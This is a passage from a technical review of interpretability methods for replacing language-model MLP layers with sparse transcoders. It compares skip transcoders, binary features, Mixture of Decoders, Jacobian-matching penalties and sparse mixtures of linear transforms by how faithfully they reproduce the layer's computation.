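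This goes beyond matching outputs, because it uses the adapters to predict how the original model will respond to a change. The prediction is fairly easy, though, because Hu and colleagues had selected most of these features for write directions that promote words like "wait". Subtracting such a direction should make those words rarer even if the model has no part that matches the feature.

Training on the output and on mixtures takes roughly three times as much computation as training adapters on reconstruction alone. An adapter for the 7-billion-parameter pair took four and a half days to train on two A100 GPUs.

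## Adding an affine bypass to a transcoder

End-to-end training and bridging losses change what a transcoder has to match. A skip transcoder keeps the ordinary target, the output of one MLP, and changes the transcoder itself. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that maps the input straight to the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

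$W_1$ is the encoder and $W_2$ the decoder. The last two terms are the affine bypass, which acts on every token regardless of which features are active and is not counted in L0. The loss is the plain MSE. $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the mean of the MLP's outputs, so the transcoder begins training as a constant function with an FVU of 1.

### The rank of a sparse transcoder

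The reason for the bypass is a limit on how a sparse transcoder can respond to changes in its input. While the set of active features stays the same, a TopK transcoder is a linear map plus a constant. Its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for every other feature. With $k$ active features, this product has rank at most $k$, so small changes to the input can move the output in at most $k$ independent directions. In GPT-2 small, with its 768-wide residual stream, 32 active features leave at least 736 independent directions in which a small change to the input has no effect on the transcoder's output.

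An MLP's Jacobian has the same form, with the derivatives of its neurons' nonlinearities on the diagonal. But each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so even if only half of them respond to a change, the Jacobian's rank can reach 768, the full width of the residual stream. This difference in rank limits Jacobian alignment. If an MLP responded equally strongly in all 768 directions, no transcoder with 32 active features could score above $\sqrt{32/768} \approx 0.20$. Real layers respond more strongly in some directions than in others, which raises the limit but does not remove it.

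*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit as one on outputs, each of which must lie in the $k$-dimensional space spanned by the active features' write directions. This limit is easier to avoid than the limit on responses, because different tokens activate different features, and a single feature can write any one vector if its direction is right.

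With the bypass, the Jacobian becomes

$$J_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1 + W_{\text{skip}}$$

This matrix can have full rank. However, the added part is the same for every input, so it can match the MLP's average response but not how that response varies. Subtracting the Jacobians at two inputs cancels $W_{\text{skip}}$ and leaves a matrix of rank at most $2k$, or 64 in the example. In the original MLP, hundreds of neurons may switch on or off between two tokens, so the difference between its Jacobians can have a much higher rank.

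### A straight line in place of a ReLU

A layer with one input and one output is enough to show what a bypass can hide. Suppose the layer computes $y = \text{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1. The best affine fit is

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The variance of $y$ is 5/48, and the fit accounts for 4/48, or 80% of it. With no active features, a skip transcoder can therefore reach an FVU of 0.2, while an ordinary transcoder has an FVU of 1 at best.

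Yet the slope of 1/2 is wrong at every nonzero input, because ReLU has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it, and 1/2 is the average of the two. Raising $x$ from −0.8 to −0.4 leaves the layer's output at 0 but raises the bypass's output by 0.2. A loss that compared Jacobians would penalise this mismatch, but the bypass's fit has the lowest MSE available without features.

Features can bring the error down to zero and still leave the mechanism open, because

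$$\text{ReLU}(x) = x + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A skip transcoder can reproduce a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ in two ways. It can use a feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and a bypass of zero, or a feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ and a bypass with a slope of 1. Both are exact on every input, so their Jacobians also agree. But the second feature is active only when the neuron is off, so anyone who labelled it from the text that activates it would describe the opposite of what the neuron detects. Sparsity can favour this second version. If $x$ is positive on 90% of tokens, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is active on 90% of them and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ on only 10%.

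The bypass is faithful where the layer acts linearly. If the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x + 2)$, then $x + 2$ is positive on all of these inputs, so the neuron always outputs $x + 2$. The affine fit then explains all the variance and has the right slope everywhere in the range.

In a real MLP, neurons of both sorts contribute to the same $W_{\text{skip}}$, and the FVU cannot separate their contributions. Refitting the bypass on subsets of the data could help. For $\text{ReLU}(x)$, the fitted slope is 1 on positive inputs and 0 on negative ones, whereas for $\text{ReLU}(x + 2)$ it is 1 on both. Researchers could fit $W_{\text{skip}}$ separately on code and on prose to see whether it changes, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

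### Lower loss at the same number of features

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared skip transcoders with SAEs on three models, and with ordinary transcoders on the smallest. The table shows the increase in CE loss as a percentage of the original model's loss.

| Model | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M ($k = 32$) | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
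| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Only the Pythia row isolates the effect of the bypass, which cut the loss increase by about 40%. The other rows compare skip transcoders with SAEs, which have no bypass and also take as input the same vector they reconstruct. That makes the SAE's task easier. On Pythia, the ordinary transcoder did slightly worse than the SAE, and the skip transcoder did better than both.

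The added parameter count explains little of the gain. In the skip transcoders that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 3B, the bypass added about 10 million parameters to 604 million. However, the bypass uses all of its parameters on every token. For a stream 768 numbers wide, $W_{\text{skip}}$ has about 590,000 entries, twelve times as many as the encoder and decoder weights of 32 active features combined. A comparison at equal $k$ counts only the active features and leaves out this dense map.

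Small percentages can also conceal a substantial loss of performance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, put a skip transcoder with 32 active features in place of a single MLP of Pythia 160M. The model's loss rose to roughly that of an early checkpoint that had seen only 25% of the training data. (The comparison is rough, because on their prompts the loss did not fall steadily during training.)

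The bypass did not make the features harder to interpret. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose had a language model write explanations of the features, then tested the explanations in two automated ways. In detection, a model uses the explanation to judge whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether a highlighted token does. According to the summary in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), transcoders with and without the bypass both scored higher on average than SAEs, and the bypass improved reconstruction without lowering the scores.

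But these scores cover only the features. If training moves part of the computation into $W_{\text{skip}}$, that part is no longer explained, so it cannot lower the average. The scores could even rise because the computation that was hardest to explain moved into the bypass.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a stricter test of the explanations, which covered the skip transcoder's features but not its bypass. They replaced the encoder with a predictor, a language model that predicted each feature's activation from its explanation. With all 32,768 features predicted this way, the model containing the transcoder did only slightly better than with the MLP's output set to zero, because the explanations were too broad. The predictor correctly ruled out only about 80% of inactive features. Even at 99%, it would have wrongly activated more than 300 features per token, when only 32 should be active. This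 failure concerns the explanations more than the bypass, but it shows that explanations can score well on detection and fuzzing and still be far from a usable description of the layer.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did not trace circuits, test interventions or examine what $W_{\text{skip}}$ contains, so their comparison provides evidence only about outputs and readable features. Paulo and Belrose again left a deeper analysis of $W_{\text{skip}}$ for future work. Most of what researchers know about skip transcoders in circuits comes from later work by other groups.

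### Following a dense map through an attribution graph

Ignoring paths through attention, an edge between two features on the same token in an ordinary attribution graph depends on a single dot product. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes these edges with one backward pass from the target feature's input. It stops the gradients at the outputs of earlier MLPs so that only direct effects remain.

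A bypass adds routes through the MLPs in between. If feature $s$ is in layer $\ell$ and feature $t$ is in a later layer $m$, then, ignoring attention and normalisation, the edge becomes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^\top \left(I + W_{\text{skip}}^{m-1}\right) \cdots \left(I + W_{\text{skip}}^{\ell+1}\right) d_s$$

where the superscripts are layer numbers. At every layer in between, the signal can stay in the residual stream (the $I$) or go through the bypass. With ten such layers, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes between the two features.

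Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reply that linear paths can be handled, and they are right about the calculation. Once attention and normalisation are fixed, every factor is linear, so the sum is exact. A single backward pass can compute it if gradients flow through the bypass but still stop at the features.

The edge is harder to interpret, though. Suppose $s$ writes in the direction $(1, 0)$ and $t$ reads from $(0, 1)$. The dot product is 0, so an ordinary graph shows no edge. If the bypass of a layer in between turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 0.5)$ and $s$ has an activation of 2, the new graph shows an edge of weight 1. All of that weight comes through the bypass matrix, which nobody has interpreted. And if the real MLP passes this signal on in some contexts and blocks it in others, the bypass still adds the same contribution in both, which the features have to correct.

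#### Better reconstruction, worse graphs

Neuronpedia's overview describes a hope that skip transcoders would be a substitute for CLTs with fewer parameters. A feature in an early layer writes to the residual stream, and each later layer's bypass turns what it wrote into a further contribution. The feature therefore has "effective decoders" in later layers, much like a CLT feature. A 12-layer CLT needs 78 decoder matrices, while skip transcoders need 12 decoders and 12 much smaller bypass matrices. However, all the features share each bypass, so what each one writes at a later layer cannot be set independently.

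On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally worse, except at very high sparsity. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they seemed to have some advantage over ordinary transcoders, though a smaller one than CLTs had. On both models, skip transcoders had lower replacement scores than ordinary transcoders with the same reconstruction error.

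The researchers think that the bypass transfers errors from earlier layers. What it reads is partly the work of earlier features and partly the error terms that correct them:

$$W_{\text{skip}}\,h = W_{\text{skip}}\,h_{\text{features}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,h_{\text{errors}}$$

The features and the bypass both help reconstruct the MLP's output, so both lower the MSE. The replacement score, however, counts only influence that comes from features. If 30% of the bypass's contribution comes from earlier errors, the whole contribution improves the reconstruction, but only 70% of it counts as explained. The rank argument supports this account. As long as its active features stay the same, an ordinary transcoder transmits an earlier error only along the $k$ directions those features read, whereas a full-rank bypass transmits it in every direction.

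They also fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 to reduce both reconstruction error and the KL divergence at the output when every MLP is replaced. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the average FVU barely changed (0.226 to 0.23), but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The replacement model's predictions were closer to the original's, while slightly less of the influence on them passed through features. The researchers did not pursue this further, but suggest that weighting reconstruction more heavily might have helped.

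An incremental CLT saves memory by letting a feature accumulate activation over successive layers and giving it one decoder per layer, which it shares with earlier versions of itself. Without a bypass, incremental CLTs performed about as well as ordinary transcoders of the same size, but adding one let them match full CLTs. The researchers were still investigating why.

#### Smaller graphs on Gemma 3

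The largest release of skip transcoders so far is part of Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer, with and without a bypass, and CLTs in both versions for the two smallest models. Google DeepMind (2025) says that skip transcoders and CLTs make multi-step computations easier to decipher.

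There is little published evidence for the bypass. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found that a bypass lowered the FVU at a given L0 for both transcoders and CLTs. They also built attribution graphs for one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the 1-billion-parameter model. With a bypass, fewer features accounted for any given share of the total influence.

McDougall and colleagues counted how many features a graph needs, while the GPT-2 result measured how much of the influence avoids error terms, so the two results may not conflict even though they look opposite. A bypass can reduce the feature count by doing part of the computation itself, which then appears in the graph as edges instead of features. The smaller graph is easier to read, but it may also leave more of the computation inside dense matrices.

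### What the bypass might represent

McDougall and colleagues give the most developed argument that a bypass is faithful. They start from cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. If a layer merely carries forward or rotates something that earlier layers computed, an ordinary transcoder has to use features to represent it. A bypass can represent it with a linear map, leaving the features for what is new or nonlinear. They call this more faithful and expect it to give cleaner attributions.

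The argument is sound if the layer really does carry the signal forward linearly, but less convincing if the layer amplifies the signal only above some threshold. A threshold can filter out the weak interference that superposition causes, which a linear map would pass on along with the signal. A transcoder trained on MSE would still use the bypass in this case if this reduced the average error, as it does for the single ReLU.

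Oldfield and colleagues compare the bypass to a shared expert, a component that some models apply to every token so that more specialised components can handle what is particular to each. The comparison fits the architecture because the bypass is always on. But a shared transformation in the transcoder need not correspond to a separate part of the MLP. In the ReLU example, the shared line $\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{4}$ exists only because it is the best average of two different behaviours.

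These interpretations describe what a bypass could do, and none is based on inspecting trained weights. The measurements so far do not support treating every gain from a linear term as a gain in understanding. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that adding linear terms to pruned neurons improved FVU but not KL divergence.

### Features that are only on or off

Quirke and colleagues built skip transcoders whose feature activations are either 0 or 1. They worried that the exact strength of an ordinary feature's activation may carry uninterpretable information, since many features are interpretable only when they fire strongly. For instance, one feature in their ordinary skip transcoder fired strongly inside Python documentation and weakly in a wide range of other contexts.

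For faithfulness, this design has a striking consequence. A binary feature adds the same vector however strongly the input matches it, so a small change to the input has no effect through the features unless it turns one on or off. Everywhere else, the Jacobian is just

$$J_{\text{binary}}(x) = W_{\text{skip}}$$

With binary features, the replacement responds to small input changes the same way on every token. An MLP's response varies with context, so the replacement cannot match it across contexts, however well it matches the MLP's outputs.

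Their experiments used two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. On the smaller one, binary features had higher average interpretability scores than ordinary ones, but they also increased CE loss more. Binary transcoders learned more features that fired extremely often, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning. No ordinary feature in the same layer was active on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each feature fired, the binary features were often less interpretable than the ordinary ones. In a single training run on the larger model, binary features did better, with a weighted fuzzing score of 0.80 compared with 0.66 for ordinary ones.

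Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. They suspect that training moved the uninterpretable information out of low activations and into the features that fire constantly. If so, training could also move such information into a bypass, which is always on and which no interpretability score covers.

### Mixtures of decoders

Oldfield and colleagues respond to the rank limit by replacing the features themselves. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) activates a few "experts" per token, each of which is a whole linear map instead of a single write direction:

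$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_n a_n W_n^\top z = (C^\top a) \odot (D^\top z)$$

Here $a$ holds the sparse activations of the experts, and $z$ is a dense hidden layer with as many units as the original MLP. $D$ is a decoder shared by all experts, $C$ has one row $c_n$ for each expert, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each expert therefore rescales the entries of the shared decoder's output. If $D^\top z$ is $(2, 3)$ and the only active expert has an activation of 1 and $c_n = (1, 0.5)$, the output is $(2, 1.5)$.

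In matrix form, $W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n)$. If $c_n$ contains no zeros, the diagonal matrix is invertible, so $W_n has the same rank as $D$. A single expert can therefore have as high a rank as the original decoder. Different tokens use different experts, so the high-rank part of the response can change from one input to another, which a fixed $W_{\text{skip}}$ does not allow.

Across four models of up to 3 billion parameters, MxDs preserved the model's loss better than transcoders and skip transcoders at every level of sparsity. The comparison used dictionaries with about the same number of parameters, such as an MxD with 21,490 experts and transcoders with 24,576 features on GPT-2 small. The MxDs' reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller, and the loss hardly depended on how many experts were active. The experts also did about as well as transcoder features at detecting known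 concepts and steering the model's output text.

Oldfield and colleagues treat accurate reconstruction as some evidence that the parts of an MxD together emulate the original layer faithfully. This evidence is weak because sparsity applies only to the experts. Suppose one expert is always on, with a constant activation of 1 and a scale of 1 in every position. The MxD could then copy the original MLP's weights into its dense hidden layer and $D$. It would reproduce the MLP perfectly with an L0 of 1 without explaining anything about how the MLP works.

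The trained MxDs learned something partly like an affine bypass, a shared expert that performs a common transformation. Oldfield and colleagues found that they could train MxDs without a shared expert and lose only a little performance, so it does not explain all of their advantage. But those versions still compute with thousands of dense hidden units, and labelling the experts does not make those units any easier to interpret than the neurons they replace.

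## Penalising differences between the Jacobians

A bypass gives a transcoder more ways to respond to its input, but the training loss still compares only outputs. Olah proposed comparing the responses too. His method, Jacobian matching, adds a third term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \mu\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{TC}}(x)\|_F^2$$

$S(z)$ is the sparsity penalty, and $\mu$ is the weight of the new term. The squared Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$, is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Unlike Jacobian alignment, this penalty also depends on how strong the responses are.

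### Why the Jacobian describes a ReLU layer

The obvious place to look for a layer's mechanism is its weights, but many sets of weights describe the same layer. Reordering the neurons changes nothing, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. The Jacobian is the same for all these versions. If neuron $i$ reads the direction $w_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$, then

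$$J(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active at } x} u_i w_i^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. A neuron with $w = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2)$ contributes a single non-zero entry, a 2, because raising the first input by 1 raises the second output by 2. A neuron with $w = (2, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$ contributes the same matrix.

A single Jacobian gives only the sum of the active neurons' outer products, but comparing Jacobians across many inputs can separate them. If one neuron switches off between two inputs and no other neuron switches on or off, the difference between the two Jacobians is that neuron's outer product. Olah therefore treats the function from inputs to Jacobians as a natural standard form for the layer's parameters that also records which neurons are active together.

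However, two layers can have the same Jacobian everywhere, and so compute the same function up to a constant, while having different parts, as $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $x + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ do. The penalty therefore rewards layers for responding alike to small changes in the input, even if their parts differ.

The penalty helps most where the training data don't determine how the output responds to changes in the input. If inputs fill a region densely, a low MSE throughout the region already keeps the slopes roughly right. But if the data repeat a single input, the MSE fixes the output at that input and barely constrains it at nearby ones.

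### The penalty at the repeated point

Olah's absolute-value model has exactly such an input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, on which a transcoder learned to use one datapoint feature in place of three single-entry features. All three non-zero entries of $p$ are positive, so the original layer copies each of them independently, and this part of its Jacobian is the identity matrix. The datapoint feature $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ also outputs $p$, but each output depends equally on all three inputs:

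$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reconstruction error at $p$ is zero, while the Jacobian penalty is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal.

The feature can lower the penalty by using a smaller slope. $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{3}\, p \cdot x)$ still outputs $p$ at $p$, and its Jacobian has $\tfrac{1}{3}$ in every position, which reduces the penalty to 2. No single feature can do better, because its Jacobian has rank 1 and the identity here has rank 3. But this feature is active whenever the first three entries have a positive sum, so it can no longer memorise $p$ without interfering elsewhere. If each entry is non-zero a tenth of the time, it is active on about 14% of ordinary inputs, compared with one in 48,000 for the original datapoint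 feature.

Without the Jacobian penalty, repeating $p$ more often strengthens the incentive to memorise it. The penalty applies at $p$ itself, so it grows with repetition at the same rate as the benefit of using fewer active features. Each time $p$ appears, using one feature instead of three lowers the loss by $2\lambda$, but the mismatched Jacobian raises it by $6\mu$. For this feature, memorisation therefore no longer lowers the loss once $\mu$ exceeds $\lambda/3$, however often $p$ appears.

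In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the datapoint feature and greatly lowered his measure of memorisation. The features for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated, so the transcoder did not fully recover the original neurons. He calls the note very preliminary and claims only that the problem looks tractable, not that the penalty is the ideal solution.

### Estimating the penalty from random directions

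For GPT-2 small, an MLP's output is 768 numbers but its Jacobian has about 590,000. Computing the whole matrix takes 768 separate derivative calculations for every token. Olah avoids this by testing one random direction $v$ at a time. Write $A$ for the difference between the two Jacobians. If the entries of $v$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = I$ and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Av\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big[v^\top A^\top A\, v\big] = \text{tr}\big(A^\top A\; \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\big) = \text{tr}(A^\top A) = \|A\|_F^2$$

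If $v$ instead has length 1 in $n$ dimensions, the average comes out $n$ times too small, which a constant factor corrects.

At $p$, the difference $A$ has zeros on the diagonal and entries of size 1 elsewhere. Suppose each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 at random. Then $\|Av\|^2$ is 12 in the two of eight cases where all three signs agree and 4 in the other six, so its average is 6, the same as the full penalty. A single draw gives a noisy estimate, but training averages over many draws.

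In a ReLU transcoder, though, the penalty's gradient gives no direct signal about which features should be active, because slightly changing a feature's bias doesn't change the Jacobian unless the feature switches on or off. The gradient can still adjust the weights of the features that are active on a token.

#### Noise in place of derivatives

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that matching Jacobians is equivalent to ordinary output matching with noise added to the inputs. Let $g$ be the difference between the MLP and the transcoder, and let $\varepsilon$ be small random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. Leaving aside curvature,

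$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x + \varepsilon)\|^2 \approx \|g(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2 \|J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{TC}}(x)\|_F^2$$

For the datapoint feature at $p$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average squared error from zero to about 0.06. Anyone training a transcoder could train on this error directly by perturbing the inputs and running the original MLP on them to get new targets.

Random noise may be an inefficient way to penalise these differences. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that real data usually lie near a low-dimensional surface, so most random directions point away from any input the network will receive and carry little information. It instead chooses directions using the Jacobian of the network being copied.

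That is good advice for training an accurate copy, but it suits faithfulness less well. In the earlier example, a layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and its replacement computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, with $x_1 = x_2$ on all ordinary text. Moving along $(1, 1)$, the only direction in which the data vary, changes both outputs equally. The error shows up only along $(1, -1)$, where ordinary text never varies but a researcher might well intervene. In a wide residual stream, most of the penalty could still fall on directions that nobody will ever test, and there is no obvious rule for choosing which directions to include.

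### Gradient masking and superposition

A transcoder might also satisfy the Jacobian penalty while still using the wrong mechanism. Olah compares this to gradient masking, in which networks learn to manipulate their own gradients, a problem known from research on adversarial attacks. A feature's contribution to the Jacobian depends on its weights, not on how strongly it is active. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can therefore be barely active and incur almost no L1 penalty, yet still change the Jacobian a lot.

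This could work at the repeated point $p$, for example. The gentler datapoint feature alone leaves a penalty of 2. Suppose we add two features that read and write along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$, each with an activation of 0.001 at $p$. The three features together have exactly the right Jacobian there, and the output is off by less than 0.002. With write directions of length 1, their activations sum to about 1.73, compared with 3 for the faithful mechanism, so an L1 penalty still favours the unfaithful solution. A penalty on the number of active features would favour neither, since both use three.

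Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps significantly here because it is closer to counting active features. It probably narrows the loophole without closing it, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. An activation of 0.001 still adds only about 0.001 to the penalty, unless the penalty first multiplies the activation by a large constant.

The two extra features would also be active on many ordinary inputs and cause errors there. Confining their activity to inputs near $p$ takes large weights that nearly cancel, along with the very negative biases that Olah describes. He suggests a further penalty on the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its read direction times the length of its write direction. This would penalise the large cancelling weights, but he did not report testing it.

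The second difficulty is that the true Jacobian may be the wrong target. If a model stores features in superposition, one feature may be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When only that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value, which belongs to the feature, and nine small ones, which are side effects of sharing the neurons. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds in each of its independent directions.)

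Suppose the large value is 3 and the nine small ones are each 1, so the squares add up to 18. A transcoder that captured only the feature would have a penalty of 9 and a Jacobian alignment of $\sqrt{9/18} \approx 0.71$. To lower the penalty further, it would have to use features to represent the side effects, which researchers use sparse dictionaries to remove. Reducing the penalty to zero would reproduce the behaviour of the original neurons, including the blur. Olah concludes that transcoders should move closer to the true Jacobian without matching it perfectly, but he gives no rule for where to stop.

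Most transcoders could not get that far anyway, because of their limited rank. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who measured alignment in released transcoders without training on it, also calculated the highest value that any transcoder could reach with a given number of active features:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_{L_0}^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$ are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian. In the example above, a transcoder with one active feature has a ceiling of 0.71, and reaching it would be the best possible result on both counts. In a real layer, nobody knows which singular values belong to features and which are blur, so a score below 1 is hard to interpret.

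### Earlier work on training with derivatives

Fitting a function's derivatives along with its values predates transcoders. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) added a loss on derivatives to the usual loss on outputs, and used the same projection onto random vectors to reduce the computation. They wanted to train more accurate networks with less data. For example, determining a straight segment of a function takes the values at two points, or the value and slope at one.

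On six of seven standard test functions, networks trained to match both values and derivatives had much lower test error than networks trained on values alone, often by orders of magnitude. When small networks were trained to imitate agents that play three Atari games, matching derivatives brought their choices closer to the original agents' in every setting, most clearly when there was little training data.

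The exception among the test functions was Ackley's function, which is covered in small, steep bumps. With few training points, matching its slopes made the fit worse, because the slope at one point was a poor guide to the function nearby. The same could happen with a language model's MLP if many neurons switch on or off between one typical input and the next, because the Jacobian at a token would then describe too small a region to be useful.

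A perfect score on the training data also doesn't guarantee the right response on other inputs. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can fit any values and any derivatives at a finite set of points, even derivatives unrelated to the function that produced the values. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proved that training can reach such a fit for directional derivatives if the network is wide enough and the inputs are sufficiently separated. Transcoders are very wide, so they could in principle memorise Jacobians as well as outputs. Sparsity makes this harder because matching a Jacobian of rank 3 takes at least three active features, which is why memorising $p$ no longer saves any active features.

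#### Does the mechanism transfer?

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested something closer to Olah's question by training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" and checking whether it relied on the same clues. Each image in their main dataset could contain three clues to its label: an ordinary photograph, a picture of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position revealed the label. They identified which clues a network used by changing or removing one at a time. They tried all 49 combinations of clues in the teacher's and student's training data.

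With ordinary output matching, students tended to learn the easiest clue, the box, and ignore the pictures. They could also learn clues their teachers had never used if those clues were in the students' own data. Adding a Jacobian penalty made this less common and improved the student's performance for some clues that only the teacher had learned. Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalty often helps but does not transfer mechanisms perfectly.

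This is encouraging, though they define a mechanism by behaviour, so two networks share one if their predictions depend on the same clues, whatever happens inside. Their penalty also compares whole networks, from pixels to predictions, while Olah's compares single layers.

A penalty on the whole network's Jacobian would miss the one-step shortcut that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can take in the XOR network, because the shortcut has the same slopes as the original with respect to the inputs. A penalty on layer 1's Jacobian would detect it. On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the real neuron $i$ responds with a slope of 1 to each of the four intermediate values, while a CLT with no features in that layer responds to none of them, which gives a penalty of 4. But the same penalty would also apply to a CLT that had correctly merged repeated features, since its later layers also stop responding to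 their own inputs. Matching every layer's Jacobian would therefore remove much of the reason for using a CLT.

#### No test on a language model

Nobody seems to have published a test of Jacobian matching on transcoders for a real language model. Olah mentions that colleagues at Anthropic were working on how his ideas might relate to real models. Almost a year later, the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still described the method as a proposed solution, citing only his note, and stated that the penalty forces a transcoder to learn a more similar computational procedure. A toy model with one repeated input is weak evidence for this claim, and it is still unknown how much the penalty would worsen a real transcoder's reconstruction or sparsity.

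### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Anthropic researchers have published results on real models for a different route to the same end, which is to change the architecture so that its Jacobian can come closer to the MLP's. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the transcoder's features with "transforms", each of which applies a whole matrix to the input:

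$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The direction $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, and the low-rank matrix $U_t V_t$ determines what it does. The resulting model is called a MOLT. Like a transcoder, it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Its sparsity penalty multiplies each transform's activation by the Frobenius norm of $U_t V_t$.

Part of the motivation came from arithmetic. Transcoders had broken it up into lookup features for cases such as a 6 plus a 9. If the model places numbers around a circle, adding 3 is the same rotation from any starting number, and one matrix can perform it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations.

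The effect on the Jacobian follows from differentiating the formula. If $\phi$ is a ReLU, each active transform contributes

$$a_t\, U_t V_t + (U_t V_t\, x)\, e_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ is its activation. The first part can have a rank as high as the matrix itself, and the second adds at most 1. Five active transforms of rank 32 can therefore reach a rank of 165, while five transcoder features stop at 5. As in the Mixture of Decoders, the high-rank part can change from one input to the next.

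On an 18-layer research model, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders with the same L0. Alignment also seemed to fall as the transcoders grew, but stayed more stable for MOLTs. Neither was trained on the Jacobian, so Goodhart's law is less of a concern than it would be with a Jacobian penalty. Larger dictionaries normally reconstruct better, so the transcoder result suggests that scaling up a dictionary can improve reconstruction without making its response more faithful.

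In a separate test on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs achieved a better combination of reconstruction error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, the largest of which had about 10 million features. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may have hurt the large transcoders' results.

However, comparing at equal L0 favours MOLTs. The best MOLTs on Haiku used transforms with ranks from 32 to 512, averaging about 83. A transform of rank 83 has roughly as many weights as 83 transcoder features but counts as one active unit. The researchers matched the total number of parameters but not the number in use on a given token, which is what a person has to make sense of.

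A higher possible rank does not guarantee the right Jacobian either. In the absolute-value model, a MOLT could memorise $p$ with one transform that copies its input and is active only near $p$, so that $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)\,x$. The copying part has the correct Jacobian, the identity, but the gate adds 1 to each of the nine entries. The penalty would be 9, higher than the datapoint feature's 6.

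A MOLT differs from the Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield and colleagues developed at around the same time, mainly in that it learns a separate low-rank matrix for each transform. The Mixture of Decoders instead learns full-rank matrices that share most of their parameters. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that low rank encourages narrower, more readable transforms, but they had not compared the two methods.

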